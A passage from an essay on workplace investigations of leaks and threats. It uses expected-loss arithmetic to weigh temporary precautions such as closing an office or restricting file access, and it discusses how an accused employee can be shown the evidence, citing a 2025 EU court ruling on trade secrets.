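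A stronger objection is that some harms could happen while the company is still checking. Under the earlier rule for precautions, the company can reasonably act first when the expected loss during the check exceeds the cost of a temporary measure. Suppose a named person threatens to attack an office tomorrow. If there is a 5% chance that the threat is real and an attack would do $10 million of harm, the expected loss is $500,000. Closing the office for the day costs $100,000, so the company should close it and investigate in the meantime. It should also contact the police, who can check things that a company can't, and give them the original messages instead of a model's summary.

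A leak that has already happened rarely justifies the same hurry, because only further leaks can add to the harm during the check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leaker, whoever it is, will send another file within two days and do $50,000 of harm, which makes the expected loss $5,000. Suspending the engineer, who has a 4% chance of being the leaker, would prevent at most $200 of that loss. Closing the sensitive files to all 25 people for two days would prevent far more without singling anyone out.

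A temporary measure should have an end date and be easy to reverse. If the company must suspend someone before verifying the claims, it should keep paying them, tell colleagues nothing that implies guilt and continue the investigation. Otherwise a two-day precaution can become a punishment because nobody reviews the case.

The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to showing an employee the evidence against her. If she is guilty and learns about the investigation early, she may delete messages, and the evidence may reveal how the company detects leaks. The company can copy the records before telling her, which justifies a delay but not permanent silence. It can also show her the entries about her own account without explaining how it searches other accounts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming a trade secret must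 give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An employer could similarly let a reviewer from outside the security team read the whole file. If some evidence is too sensitive for either the employee or a reviewer to examine, the company shouldn't dismiss her because of it.
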